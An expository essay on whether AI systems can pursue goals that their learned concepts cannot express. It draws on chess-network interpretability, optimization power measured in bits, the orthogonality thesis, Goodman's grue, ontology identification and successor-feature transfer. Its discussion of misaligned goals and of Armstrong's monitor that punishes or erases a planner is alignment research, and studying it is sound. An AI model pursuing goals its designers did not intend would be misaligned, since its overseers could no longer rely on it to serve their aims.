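# Whether a system can optimize for goals stated outside its learned concepts

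## Optimizing power, goals and learned concepts

A machine-learning system learns from data both its abilities and the internal distinctions, such as ripe versus unripe fruit, that it uses to predict and plan. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, disagree about whether such a system could skilfully pursue a goal that its distinctions do not express. Suppose a robot has learned to sort fruit by colour and size, and nothing inside it tracks sugar content. An instruction to pick the sweetest fruit still has a definite meaning, and colour is some guide to sugar, so the robot might do better than chance. To know how far its competence extends beyond its learned concepts, we would need to know how much better than chance it could do and whether it could learn to detect sugar along the way.

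Many writers on AI safety hold that an advanced system could combine great skill with almost any final goal, including misaligned goals, which its designers did not intend. If a system can skillfully pursue only goals that its learned concepts can express, there are fewer goals it could pursue dangerously well than this view suggests. But this limit hardly matters if systems readily build new concepts to pursue a goal.

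### How a network comes to have concepts

A neural network is a large arithmetic function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs examples through it, measures the error of the output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. Nobody writes concepts into the weights, but training tends to produce weights that compute distinctions useful for reducing the error. It has no such tendency for distinctions that don't affect the error. A learned concept, or feature, is a distinction that a trained network computes internally and uses to predict or act, and it need not match any existing word.

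This process is easier to see in chess networks because people already have names for much of what matters in chess. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In one puzzle, the choice changed from queen moves that ignored the rest of the board to greedy captures, then to checks, and finally to the correct knight sacrifice. Playing strength also rose, from an Elo rating of 351 at the input to 2268 for the full network.

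Models also gain and lose concepts during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares copies of a language model saved at different stages of training, using a crosscoder, which learns one shared list of features for several copies. Features that appear across the copies mark concepts that persisted, while features unique to some copies mark concepts that emerged or disappeared.

A system's ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations it uses to represent the world. De Blanc (2011) introduced the term to this debate in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where it refers to the model an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. He assumes that a goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in that model. A programmer who writes this function by hand has to understand the states. This is easy enough if the programmer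 designed the ontology, but the states may make no sense to the programmer if the agent learned the ontology from experience.

### Rewards, world models and policies

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the system's weights to increase its expected total reward. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives each task a reward function that assigns a number to taking a given action in a given state. After training, the system can run on its learned weights without the reward.

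A world model is the part of a system that predicts what follows from its actions. In the simplest mathematical setting, it approximates a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Zhu uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports prediction or decisions. Often the system cannot observe the state directly and has to infer it, as when a robot works out where objects are from camera images. A quantity inferred this way is called a latent variable. In the standard method Zhu describes, the system first predicts the new state from its previous estimate and the last action, then uses Bayes' rule to correct the prediction with the new observation.

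Explicit search puts a world model to use. The system predicts the outcomes of candidate actions, scores each outcome against a goal that someone supplies, and takes the action that scores best. Engineers do this in model predictive control: the controller works out a plan over a limited horizon, carries out only the first step, and plans again from where it then stands. Changing the goal means changing the scoring rule, and the predictions can stay as they were. A learned policy, by contrast, is a trained mapping from situations to actions that takes no goal when it runs. Whatever it aims at, training has left in its weights. (Zhu, like many authors, also applies the word "policy" to mappings that take the task as an input.)

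AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, combines a learned network with a tree search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explains that the network gives a probability to each move (the policy output) and estimates the outcome of a position (the value output). The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes how it keeps statistics for every move, including a visit count, an average value and the policy's prior probability, and follows the branch with the highest sum of average value and an exploration bonus. When the search reaches a new position, it passes the network's value estimate back up the branch. The final visit counts become the training target for the policy, so that the next search starts from a better first guess.

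The policy alone can be very strong. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) recounts that the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, won 85 percent of its games without search against Pachi, a leading open-source program that did search. Some of that strength may come from something like search inside the network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, trained a probe, a small model that reads information off a network's internal activity, on Leela's policy network. In positions with a single best line, the probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process board states up to seven moves ahead.

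This inner look-ahead still differs from explicit search because it cannot be given a new goal, and it does not always determine which move the network plays. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzle positions in which an intermediate layer had the correct solution but the final output was a different move. In 97 percent of them, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move it chose. The late layers favored safe play, and when the researchers steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. King safety is thus a learned concept in the full sense, because changing how the network weighs it changes the moves the network plays.

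AlphaZero's search depends on learned concepts too. It usually stops well short of the end of the game and relies on a network that has learned to estimate the chance of winning. Suppose someone wanted the program to finish with as many of its pieces as possible on light squares. It could still use the rules of chess to predict each move's immediate result perfectly, but its value estimates would measure the wrong thing and its policy would direct the search towards moves that win.

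An intermediate design, the goal-conditioned policy, is a trained mapping that takes a goal as an extra input. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that broad competence of this kind requires a world model. Their environments have finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and a goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice among such sequences. They assume that the agent's chance of success on every such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. The proof presents the agent with either-or goals. A competent agent goes for the likelier alternative, so its choices give away the odds, and a procedure can reconstruct each transition probability P with an error of at most

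√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an event has probability one half, the agent is optimal (δ = 0) and goals have up to 51 steps, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most 0.1. The reconstruction also worked well on average in an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

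Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model but leaves open whether the agent plans with it. The theorem is also limited to goals that refer to the same states whose transitions the procedure recovers, so the goals and the model share one ontology from the start. Its contrapositive still has a consequence for goals outside a system's concepts. If a policy carries no accurate information about how certain states come about, it must fall short on some goals stated in terms of those states, though it need not fail badly at any particular one.

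### Optimizing power in bits

Saying how far a system falls short of a goal requires a unit. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes one based on a ranking of possible outcomes from worse to better and a measure of how much of the space of possibilities each outcome takes up. If p is the share of the space that is at least as good as the outcome the system achieved, the system's optimizing power is log₂(1/p) bits. This expresses how improbable a result at least that good would be without the system's steering.

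Suppose there is a prize in one of 64 closed boxes, arranged in eight rows of eight. A random guess finds it one time in 64, and 64 is two to the sixth power, so a system that reliably opens the right box exerts 6 bits of optimizing power. A system that can tell only which row holds the prize exerts 3 bits, because a random guess would pick the right row one time in eight. Whether it finds the prize within that row is luck. Each further bit halves the size of the target a system can hit. Yudkowsky writes in an earlier post, *Optimization* (2008), that 20 bits is enough to hit a target of one in a million.

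The number of bits depends on the baseline. A chess program exerts many bits of optimization compared with random legal moves and far fewer compared with the moves of a good club player. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explicitly defines the measure relative to a default distribution, meaning the outcomes expected if the agent did nothing or took some default action. The number also doesn't account for the resources the optimizer uses. A commenter on Yudkowsky's earlier post objected that exhaustive search would usually rank as the best optimizer. The post had already suggested dividing by those resources, so that intelligence is measured as *efficient* optimization.

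Yudkowsky also observes that optimization becomes futile if preferences are maximally disordered. An ordinary optimizer's goal depends on only a few variables, such as the position of a switch, so the optimizer can move the disorder it removes from them into variables that don't affect the goal, such as waste heat. A goal that ranked every microscopic arrangement of matter with no pattern would leave no such variables, and no set of concepts would help anyone pursue it.

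Roko, commenting on *Optimization*, argued that optimizing over a fixed set of states is a different kind of process from optimizing while the ontology itself changes. Yudkowsky replied that new concepts mostly open new paths to the same goals. He gave the example of people who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes, who want the same result as the old candle-makers but get it using physics the candle-makers did not know existed. He allowed one exception, that an agent might have to restate its final values in the new ontology, but set that problem aside. That seems safe for a goal like "a lit room", but restating the goal is most of the difficulty when the agent's concepts have never expressed it.

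### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that skill and goals vary independently. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He leaves open whether a clever agent with odd goals would count as fully rational. He also admits weak constraints, since a very simple mind may lack the memory to hold complex motivations, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

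Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, for any tractable goal, there is some possible agent that optimizes it. In the strong form, that agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond working out which actions would achieve it. The entry motivates the strong form with a thought experiment in which aliens offer people enormous wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty making paperclips for pay, so an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake should have none either.

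The strong form therefore makes an exception for goals that are themselves hard to compute. One of Arbital's examples is a goal of making a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state come out as zero as often as possible. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to steer the result, and no payment would help. Another example is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which is impossible. Neither example covers a goal that is easy enough to compute with the right concepts but that a given agent has no concepts for. The paperclip story doesn't cover this case either, because the people in it already know what a paperclip is.

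Arbital also stresses that the thesis is about the existence of at least one suitable agent, not about every architecture. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for an agent with vast but finite computing power, can optimize only functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would not be easy to rebuild it as the hypothetical "diamond maximizer", which makes large diamonds in the world. Even the weaker versions of the thesis are still disputed.

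### Existence, competence and training

A question about an unusual goal, such as the light-square goal in chess, can mean at least three things. The first is whether an agent with that goal could exist. It plainly could, because a program with enough computing time could play through every legal continuation and count the pieces on light squares at the end. The second is how well a particular trained system, such as Leela with its present weights, would do if someone gave it the goal. The answer is measured in bits of optimizing power and depends on what the network computes. The third is whether training would produce a system that pursues the goal of its own accord. Self-play with a reward for winning gives no obvious reason to expect this, though a reward for light squares might well produce such a system.

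The literature on orthogonality mostly addresses whether agents with any combination of intelligence and goals can exist, though its better statements separate this from whether people could build them. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent some arbitrary goal. Arbital lists separate claims about what people could feasibly build. "Value loadability" holds that at least one feasible development method leaves developers free to choose the goal, and "pragmatic inevitability" holds that almost all feasible methods lead to the same goal.

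In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong makes a stronger claim than most about what people could build. He restricts the thesis to goals of feasible complexity that do not refer to the agent's own intelligence, then argues that designers who could build a human-level AI could give it almost any such goal. One of his constructions joins a capable planner to a simple monitor that punishes or erases the planner whenever the goal goes unmet, much as a person with a gun to their head will work hard at a stranger's project. The monitor only has to detect whether the goal is being met, so the construction works for goals that somebody can check. It therefore depends less on the planner's concepts and more on the monitor's. For example, a monitor that cannot detect sugar will not make the fruit robot pick sweet fruit.

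Armstrong's planner would presumably also learn from its punishments, which complicates the question about competence. A system with frozen weights is limited to the concepts it already has, but one that keeps training while it pursues the goal may learn a concept it lacks, given time and data. A low score on the first attempt would then be a poor guide to how well it eventually does.

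## The ways a goal can lie outside a system's concepts

Nothing inside the fruit robot varies with sugar, so it cannot reliably pick the sweetest fruit. Goals can lie outside a system's concepts for other reasons too, and the remedy depends on the reason. Some goals need only more computation, others need data or a new concept, and a few have no remedy. The rule that a system cannot pursue what it cannot represent does not cover all these cases. It is close to a truism for the robot, but for other goals it is either false or true without explaining what stops the system.

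### States the system cannot tell apart

When the world is in state s, a system computes an internal code φ(s). A goal U gives each state a score. In the plainest sense, U lies outside the system's concepts if two states have the same code but different scores, so that φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) while U(s₁) ≠ U(s₂). For the fruit robot, two apples of equal size and colour, one sweet and one sour, are such a pair. Any choice the robot makes from its code must be the same for both.

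A state abstraction is a grouping of states that a system treats as the same. It is usually useful because it spares the system irrelevant detail. *Bad Habits* (2023), a paper on reinforcement learning, contrasts abstraction with state aliasing, where the representation holds too little information, but accepts an earlier author's point that they are two aspects of the same thing. Whether a grouping is abstraction or aliasing depends on the goal. Ignoring sugar content is a sensible abstraction for a robot that sorts by colour, but it becomes aliasing if the robot is asked to sort by sweetness.

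Large networks have blind spots of this kind. CLIP is a widely used model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers, so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction) but that DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, encodes very differently (similarity below 0.6). *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023) applies a similar method to sentences and reports, among other failures, that models do not distinguish "few", "some" and "many". Many image generators pass the user's request through CLIP first, so a request for a few apples can reach the generator encoded much like a request for many. A later component could in principle amplify the small difference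 that remains, but the generators did produce incorrect images from such requests.

If two inputs have exactly the same code, more computation cannot separate them, because any further calculation starts from that code. The remedy depends on where the difference was lost. DINOv2 separates the image pairs, so the pixels must contain the difference, and CLIP could presumably learn it from further training that rewarded the distinction. If the robot's camera registers nothing that varies with sugar, training on its pictures cannot help, and the robot needs another sensor. Until it gets one, its best option is to score each code by the average sweetness of the fruit that share it. The robot would still be pursuing the goal, though less skillfully, so the rule is slightly too strong even here.

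### Goals that need a long definition

A system may be able to express a goal only as a long, awkward combination of its concepts. The standard example is "grue", from a puzzle about prediction in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983, first published in 1955). For some future time t, a thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two hypotheses disagree about emeralds first examined after t. We therefore cannot decide what to predict from past regularities alone.

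Suppose someone gives a system the goal of owning as many grue stones as possible. The system has concepts of green and blue, a clock, and a record of which stones anyone has examined. It expects unexamined emeralds to be green, so it buys them and makes sure to examine them before t. It might also buy unopened sacks from a sapphire mine and keep them sealed until t, because blue stones count as grue if nobody examines them before then. The system makes all these predictions with ordinary concepts and uses grue only to score the outcomes. Goodman's riddle is about which concepts to predict with, and a goal can be stated in other concepts.

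In an environment small enough to list every state, this separation is exact. The dissertation *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes value iteration, the standard algorithm for planning in a known environment. It starts with arbitrary values for the states and repeatedly recalculates them:

V_new(s) = max over a of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V_old(s′) ]

P is the transition function, R is the reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The calculation uses the reward only as one number for each transition. Once those numbers are filled in, a pass through the states takes the same steps for grue stones as for green ones, however long the definition behind the numbers. Most real environments have far too many states for this, so systems in them rely on learned estimates, which may work badly for an awkward new goal. AlphaZero's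 estimates, for example, would work badly if the goal were to finish with pieces on light squares.

The rule that a system cannot pursue what it cannot represent is false for grue if "represent" means having a ready-made concept. If it means being able to build the goal out of existing concepts, the rule is true but does not rule out pursuing grue. Some of the rule's appeal may come from confusing these two readings.

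A goal can be a combination of features a system has and still have a definition too long for any physical system to store. A model with 30 yes-or-no features distinguishes 2³⁰ states, about a billion. A goal that each state either meets or fails is a set of those states, and the simplest way to define it is a list with one bit per state. There are so few short definitions that fewer than one such goal in a thousand has a definition more than ten bits shorter than the full list. A computer can easily store a billion bits, but with 300 features the list would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Almost every goal over a large set of features is therefore out of reach for any physical system. The goals that people name, including grue, are among the few with short definitions.

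### Why "unnatural" depends on a vocabulary

Green seems obviously more natural as a category than grue, but it is hard to say why. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) took a property to be any class of things, however miscellaneous. Only an infinitesimal minority of these properties could be specified in English or in the brain's own code. He singled out a small elite of natural properties, which make the things that share them resemble each other and matter to what those things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees, and blue is more natural than grue.

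Lewis used this distinction to explain how people's thoughts can have definite content. Someone's behaviour may fit a desire for a long life, but it may fit equally well a desire for a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Lewis held that we should attribute the more natural desire unless something counts against it. He made the same point with "quaddition", which gives the same answers as addition for small numbers and the answer 5 once any of the numbers passes a certain bound. A pupil doing sums intends to add, though their answers so far may fit both. But Lewis allowed that someone could decide to quadd, say to tease philosophers: "But you have to go out of your way." Naturalness therefore determines which goal to attribute by default, but it doesn't limit what an agent could aim at. The person with the Monday clause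 could pursue their desire competently with a birth certificate and a calendar.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that whether a color word's definition mentions a date depends on which words a speaker starts with, so the date in grue's definition doesn't show that grue is defective. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue if someone examines them before t and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with grue and bleen would define green as "grue if someone examines it before t, and bleen otherwise", and then green is the word whose definition mentions a date. Goodman favored green over grue because green is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions.

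Lewis wanted a firmer basis and looked to physics, which on his view discovers the perfectly natural properties. Any other property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* calls it an entirely open question whether this works. One worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* traces to Theodore Sider, is that green and grue may both need infinitely long definitions in terms of fundamental physics, which would make them equally natural. Other philosophers think the whole ranking projects human purposes onto the world. Titelbaum, in *Not Enough There There*, argues that even a real distinction between natural and nonnatural properties would not remove the difficulty for reasoning from evidence. Attempts to solve the riddle continue, as in Scorzato (2025), *A not-too-simple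 solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*.

A trained system's competence does not depend on how this argument is resolved, because what matters is the system's own vocabulary. A goal is awkward for a network if its definition in that network's features is long, regardless of its length in English or in physics. Suppose a network learns to process the files of an office that stamped approved forms in green until some date and in blue afterwards. It might well learn one feature for "approved", which is close to grue, and would then have to build green out of that feature and the date.

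Whether a property is natural therefore doesn't determine whether a system can represent it. Electric charge is about as natural as a property can be on Lewis's account, but a chess network has no way to represent it. A system can represent grue, which is thoroughly unnatural, if it can represent green, blue, time and whether an object has been examined.

### Goals in a vocabulary the system does not use

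Sometimes a system's world model already contains the information a goal needs, but nobody knows where. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* calls this an unknown representation and gives the example of an agent that is supposed to make diamonds. The agent, AIXI-tl, has vast computing power and considers every program up to a certain length and running time that might predict its sensory data. The best predictor might contain a model of the world down to individual atoms. But the designers understand only the program's output, such as the predicted signal from a camera, so they cannot write a rule that counts the diamonds in the model. In that case the agent represents diamonds but cannot pursue the goal of making them. It lacks a decoder that would identify the diamonds in its model, and more computation would not provide one.

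For trained networks, researchers can fit decoders to labelled examples, as they did with the probe that read upcoming moves from Leela's activity. This requires someone to supply the right answers, which is easy for chess positions and harder for things people can't label. The link can also be missing inside the system, as when Leela solved some chess puzzles in an intermediate layer and then got them wrong.

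A goal may instead be stated in another mind's concepts. Suppose a family asks a care robot to keep their grandmother contented. The robot might measure her pulse, posture and voice more finely than they can, and so be able to tell apart any situations that they can, but it may not group those situations the way they do. Contentment is a latent variable in the family's model of the world, and the robot's model may have no counterpart. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on AI alignment, argues that human values are mostly about variables like this. It would help for the robot to ask the family about many cases and learn to predict their verdicts. But the family can be wrong, for instance when they take a grimace for a smile, and they want her to be contented, not just to seem so to them. A robot that represents only their verdicts therefore has a different goal from the one they meant.

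A goal can also be stated in concepts that the system once used but has since replaced. Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an AI whose model treats the carbon atom as a basic object, and write its goal in terms of that object. When the AI learns nuclear physics, its new model has no such basic object, so it is unclear what the goal now refers to. Arbital calls the task of working this out utility rebinding. The answer seems easy here, since a carbon atom is an atom whose nucleus has six protons, but Arbital reports that nobody has proposed a general formula for producing such answers. More data alone will not solve the problem, because observations of nuclei do not show that the goal should now refer to them. The system needs a translation from its old concepts to its new ones, and if an old concept has split in two, someone has to choose which of the two the goal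 was about.

### Goals about nothing, and goals that nobody can check

Some goals refer to nothing real, such as making ghosts happy or building a perpetual motion machine. People have a usable concept of a perpetual motion machine and draw plans for one, but no amount of computation or data, and no new concept, will make the goal achievable. Every possible outcome is equally bad, so the system exerts 0 bits of optimizing power whatever it does. Building a machine that runs for as long as possible is ordinary engineering, but it is a different goal, and only the person who asked can say whether it would be an acceptable substitute.

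Finally, a goal may be meaningful even if no observation would ever reveal whether it had been met. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of hoping that someone who went missing ten years ago lives out a happy life. More computation would not settle whether such a goal had been met. The essay notes that even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

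A system can sometimes steer towards a goal like this anyway. For example, a system might have to choose a safe landing path for a spacecraft that will permanently lose contact with Earth before it lands. The system can use physics learned from flights that people could follow to the end, and its choice may make a safe landing far more likely, even though nobody will ever be able to confirm the result. But it can't be trained on the true outcome or corrected after a failure, so its skill is only as good as its model's ability to extend from cases that someone could observe. For the missing person, whose circumstances nobody knows, the system has almost nothing to extend from.

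## How much optimizing power is lost when a goal cuts across the concepts

The fruit robot keeps some skill at finding sweet fruit even though it cannot detect sugar. How much skill a system keeps on such a goal depends on how the outcomes that satisfy the goal are spread across the groups of outcomes it treats as the same. An invented example makes the loss easy to count.

### A worked example with 1,024 outcomes

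Suppose a process can end in any of 1,024 outcomes, all equally likely if nobody steers it. A system's concepts sort these outcomes into 64 cells of 16, forming a state abstraction. The system can bring about whichever cell it chooses, but the outcome within that cell is random.

A goal corresponds to a target T, the set of outcomes that satisfy it. The system does best by steering to the cell where target outcomes take up the largest share. Without steering, its chance of success is the target's share of all 1,024 outcomes. The gain in bits is the number of times that steering doubles this chance:

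gain = log₂ ( largest share of T in any cell / share of T among all outcomes )

If some cell lies wholly inside the target, the system can succeed every time, and the gain equals Yudkowsky's log₂(1/p).

| Target | Chance without steering | Chance with steering to a cell | Gain | Gain if the system could pick single outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole cell (16 outcomes) | 1/64 | 1 | 6 bits | 6 bits |
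| Half of each of two cells (16 outcomes) | 1/64 | 1/2 | 5 bits | 6 bits |
| 16 outcomes from 16 different cells | 1/64 | 1/16 | 2 bits | 6 bits |
| One outcome from every cell (64 outcomes) | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| A single outcome | 1/1,024 | 1/16 | 6 bits | 10 bits |

The whole cell, the two half-cells and the 16 scattered outcomes are targets of the same size, but steering gains 6 bits for the first, 5 for the second and 2 for the third. It gains nothing for the target with one outcome in every cell, because all cells are equally good.

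The loss is the gap between the last two columns, and it never exceeds 4 bits here. Target outcomes make up at least 1/16 of any cell that contains one, so a system that could pick single outcomes would raise that share to 1 with at most four doublings. Splitting every cell in two would lower the maximum loss to 3 bits. The amount of detail a system's concepts leave out therefore limits how much it can lose on an unfamiliar goal.

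Few goals are spread so evenly that each cell contains exactly one target outcome. If a coin toss decides whether each outcome belongs to the target, most cells contain about eight target outcomes, but the best of the 64 will typically contain 12 or 13. Steering to that cell raises the chance of success from a half to about three quarters, a gain of 0.6 or 0.7 bits out of a possible 1. To get this gain, the system has to know which cell is best, so it needs either a description of the goal in terms of its cells or some experience of which cells lead to success.

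A system that can recognise success and try again needs more attempts when its concepts are coarse. With the 16 scattered outcomes, each attempt has a 1 in 16 chance of success, so the system needs 16 attempts on average, while a process without steering would need 64. Recognising success requires a distinction that the cells lack, but the system needs it only after each attempt, and something outside the system can supply it. For example, the fruit robot could give each fruit to a person to taste. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) uses a similar loop for trained agents that can discover a reward only by receiving it. The method runs one of the agent's ready-made policies, observes the reward, and uses the result to choose the next one.

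Retrying is efficient only if the system can check its progress often. Suppose a project has five steps, each with a 1/16 chance of success. If the system can check and repeat each step separately, it needs 80 step attempts on average. If it can see only whether the whole project succeeded, it needs 16⁵, or about a million, attempts at the whole project. It also can't retry after an irreversible failure. But a system that is still learning might use the data from its attempts to split its cells, as AlphaZero's training builds finer concepts from wins and losses.

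Planning over groups of states works as well as planning over individual states if, within each group, every state has the same score under the goal and each action leads to the other groups with the same probabilities. A new goal doesn't change those probabilities, but it can give different scores to states in the same group. A system might therefore predict perfectly how its groups follow one another and still be unable to steer towards the states that matter within them.

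### Goals that are weighted sums of features

The features of real networks usually come in degrees, and they don't sort outcomes into neat cells. Research on reinforcement learning has exact results for one such case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that makes several goods whose prices keep changing. The amounts sold are the features φ, the prices are the weights w, and the reward for a step is

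r = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φ_d w_d

Suppose the agent has learned a policy π. For each feature, it also learns how much of that feature it can expect to collect in total, with later amounts discounted by γ, if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. These expected totals are the successor features, ψ^π(s, a). The value of the action, meaning the total reward it leads to, is then simply

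Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

When prices change, the agent replaces w and can work out at once what each of its old policies is now worth. It then chooses the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues proved that this does at least as well as every stored policy, apart from estimation errors. They also bounded how far the result falls short of the best possible policy:

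loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φ_max × distance from w to the nearest practised weights + ε )

Here φ_max is the maximum size of the feature vector and ε is the error in the stored estimates. The closer a new set of feature weights is to one the agent has trained on, the less reward the agent can lose.

In a simulated four-room building, an agent using successor features collected objects of three classes on its way to a goal. The value of each class changed every 20,000 steps, over 250 tasks. The agent's average return was more than double that of a method that reused old policies without successor features. That method's return was about double that of ordinary Q-learning, which starts from no stored policies. Versions that learned their features from the first 20 tasks also did well. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also improved on the other 8.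 But the researchers had defined its features as the distances to all 12 targets, so the features already covered the untrained goals. The arm experiment is therefore evidence about new weightings of existing concepts, not about goals outside them.

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extended the guarantee to rewards that are not weighted sums of the features. Let r be the true reward, r_i the weighted sum that stands in for it, and r_j the rewards of the practised tasks. The bound becomes

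loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( ‖r − r_i‖ + min_j ‖r_i − r_j‖ + ε )

where the double bars mean the largest difference in any state and action. The first term is the cost of the missing concept, and it grows steadily with the misfit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). A misfit of 0.05 then costs at most a tenth of that maximum, provided the other terms are zero. A misfit of one half makes the bound as large as the maximum, so it no longer guarantees anything. The bound is often pessimistic, because a bad misfit in one state that the agent hardly ever visits counts as much as a bad misfit everywhere.

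The 2018 paper also shows that an agent can use the rewards of earlier tasks as its features without losing any expressiveness. The agent can then represent a new goal exactly if that goal is a weighted sum of the earlier rewards.

### The exclusive-or of two features

Suppose the fruit robot can tell red fruit from green and large from small, and that all four combinations are equally common. Someone asks for fruit that is red or large but not both (an exclusive or). The four combinations are the robot's cells, and the target consists of two whole cells, so it lies within the robot's concepts. By the gain formula, the robot could get the full 1 bit.

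No weighted sum of the two features expresses this rule. Half of the red fruit qualify, as do half of the green, half of the large and half of the small. If the fit may include a constant, the best one gives every fruit a score of one half. Any weighted sum must miss the true reward by at least one half for some fruit, because the scores of "both" and "neither" add up to the same total as those of "red only" and "large only", while the rule requires totals of 0 and 2. The 2018 bound stops guaranteeing anything at exactly this misfit.

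The agent can even do worse than chance. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, gives the standard formula for projecting a reward onto features:

z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[rφ]

E is the average over the training data, and z is the list of weights. If each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and there is no constant feature, the formula gives both "red" and "large" a weight of one third. Fruit that is both red and large then scores highest, even though the request rules it out.

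A planner that receives the rule as a short program can pursue it perfectly well, as with grue, by using the program only to score its predictions. Those predictions must be detailed enough, though. If one crate holds a small red fruit and a large green one, and another holds a large red fruit and a small green one, both fruits in the first crate qualify and neither in the second does. Each crate contains one red fruit and one large fruit, so successor features for "red" and "large" are identical for the two crates. An agent that stores only those totals can't choose between the crates, even though it can classify every fruit it sees.

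Adding "red and large" as a third feature fixes this, because the rule equals red + large − 2 × (red and large). But the number of such products doubles with each added yes-or-no feature, so a system can store only some of them in advance. It needs either a planner or a good guess about which combinations will matter.

### Preparing for every reward at once

Successor features require someone to choose the features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, asked whether an agent could learn one compact representation from reward-free experience that would give it the best policy for any reward specified later. Their method starts from the successor measure M^π, which records how much discounted time the agent can expect to spend in each later state if it takes a given action and then follows π. The value of the action is the reward in each state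 multiplied by this time, summed over all states.

The forward-backward representation approximates the successor measure with two lists of d numbers. F(s, a, z) summarises where the agent can expect to go after action a under the policy labelled z, and B(s′, a′) summarises the ways of reaching a later state and action. Training fits the product F · B to the successor measure relative to how often each state occurs in the data. Given a reward r, the agent averages r × B over that data to get the label z = E[rB], and in each state takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. If training is perfect, this policy is optimal for every bounded reward, without any planning. If the product is off by at most ε on average from every starting point, the policy is within 3ε‖r‖/(1 − γ) of the optimum.

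The label has only d numbers, so it can't capture every reward. Touati and Ollivier write that "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0". If B holds only redness and largeness, measured as plus or minus one, a reward for their exclusive or is lost this way. Touati and Ollivier expected a small d to preserve long-range behaviour and blur local detail. In a maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal because its representation barely distinguished the goal from the squares beside it, much as in the example with 64 cells. At d = 75 the blurring was much weaker.

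Touati and Ollivier's agents handled some combinations that simpler methods cannot. With no further training, they could reach the nearer of two goals, or reach a goal while avoiding forbidden places. The value function for the nearer of two goals is not a weighted sum of the value functions for each goal, so the agents were doing more than mixing stored answers. Touati and Ollivier also found a way to handle the exclusive or. If the designers know that rewards will depend only on certain features, they can train B on those features. With enough numbers in the list, it then covers every reward that depends only on those features, even if the reward is not a weighted sum of them. For the game Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier trained B on the character's position alone.

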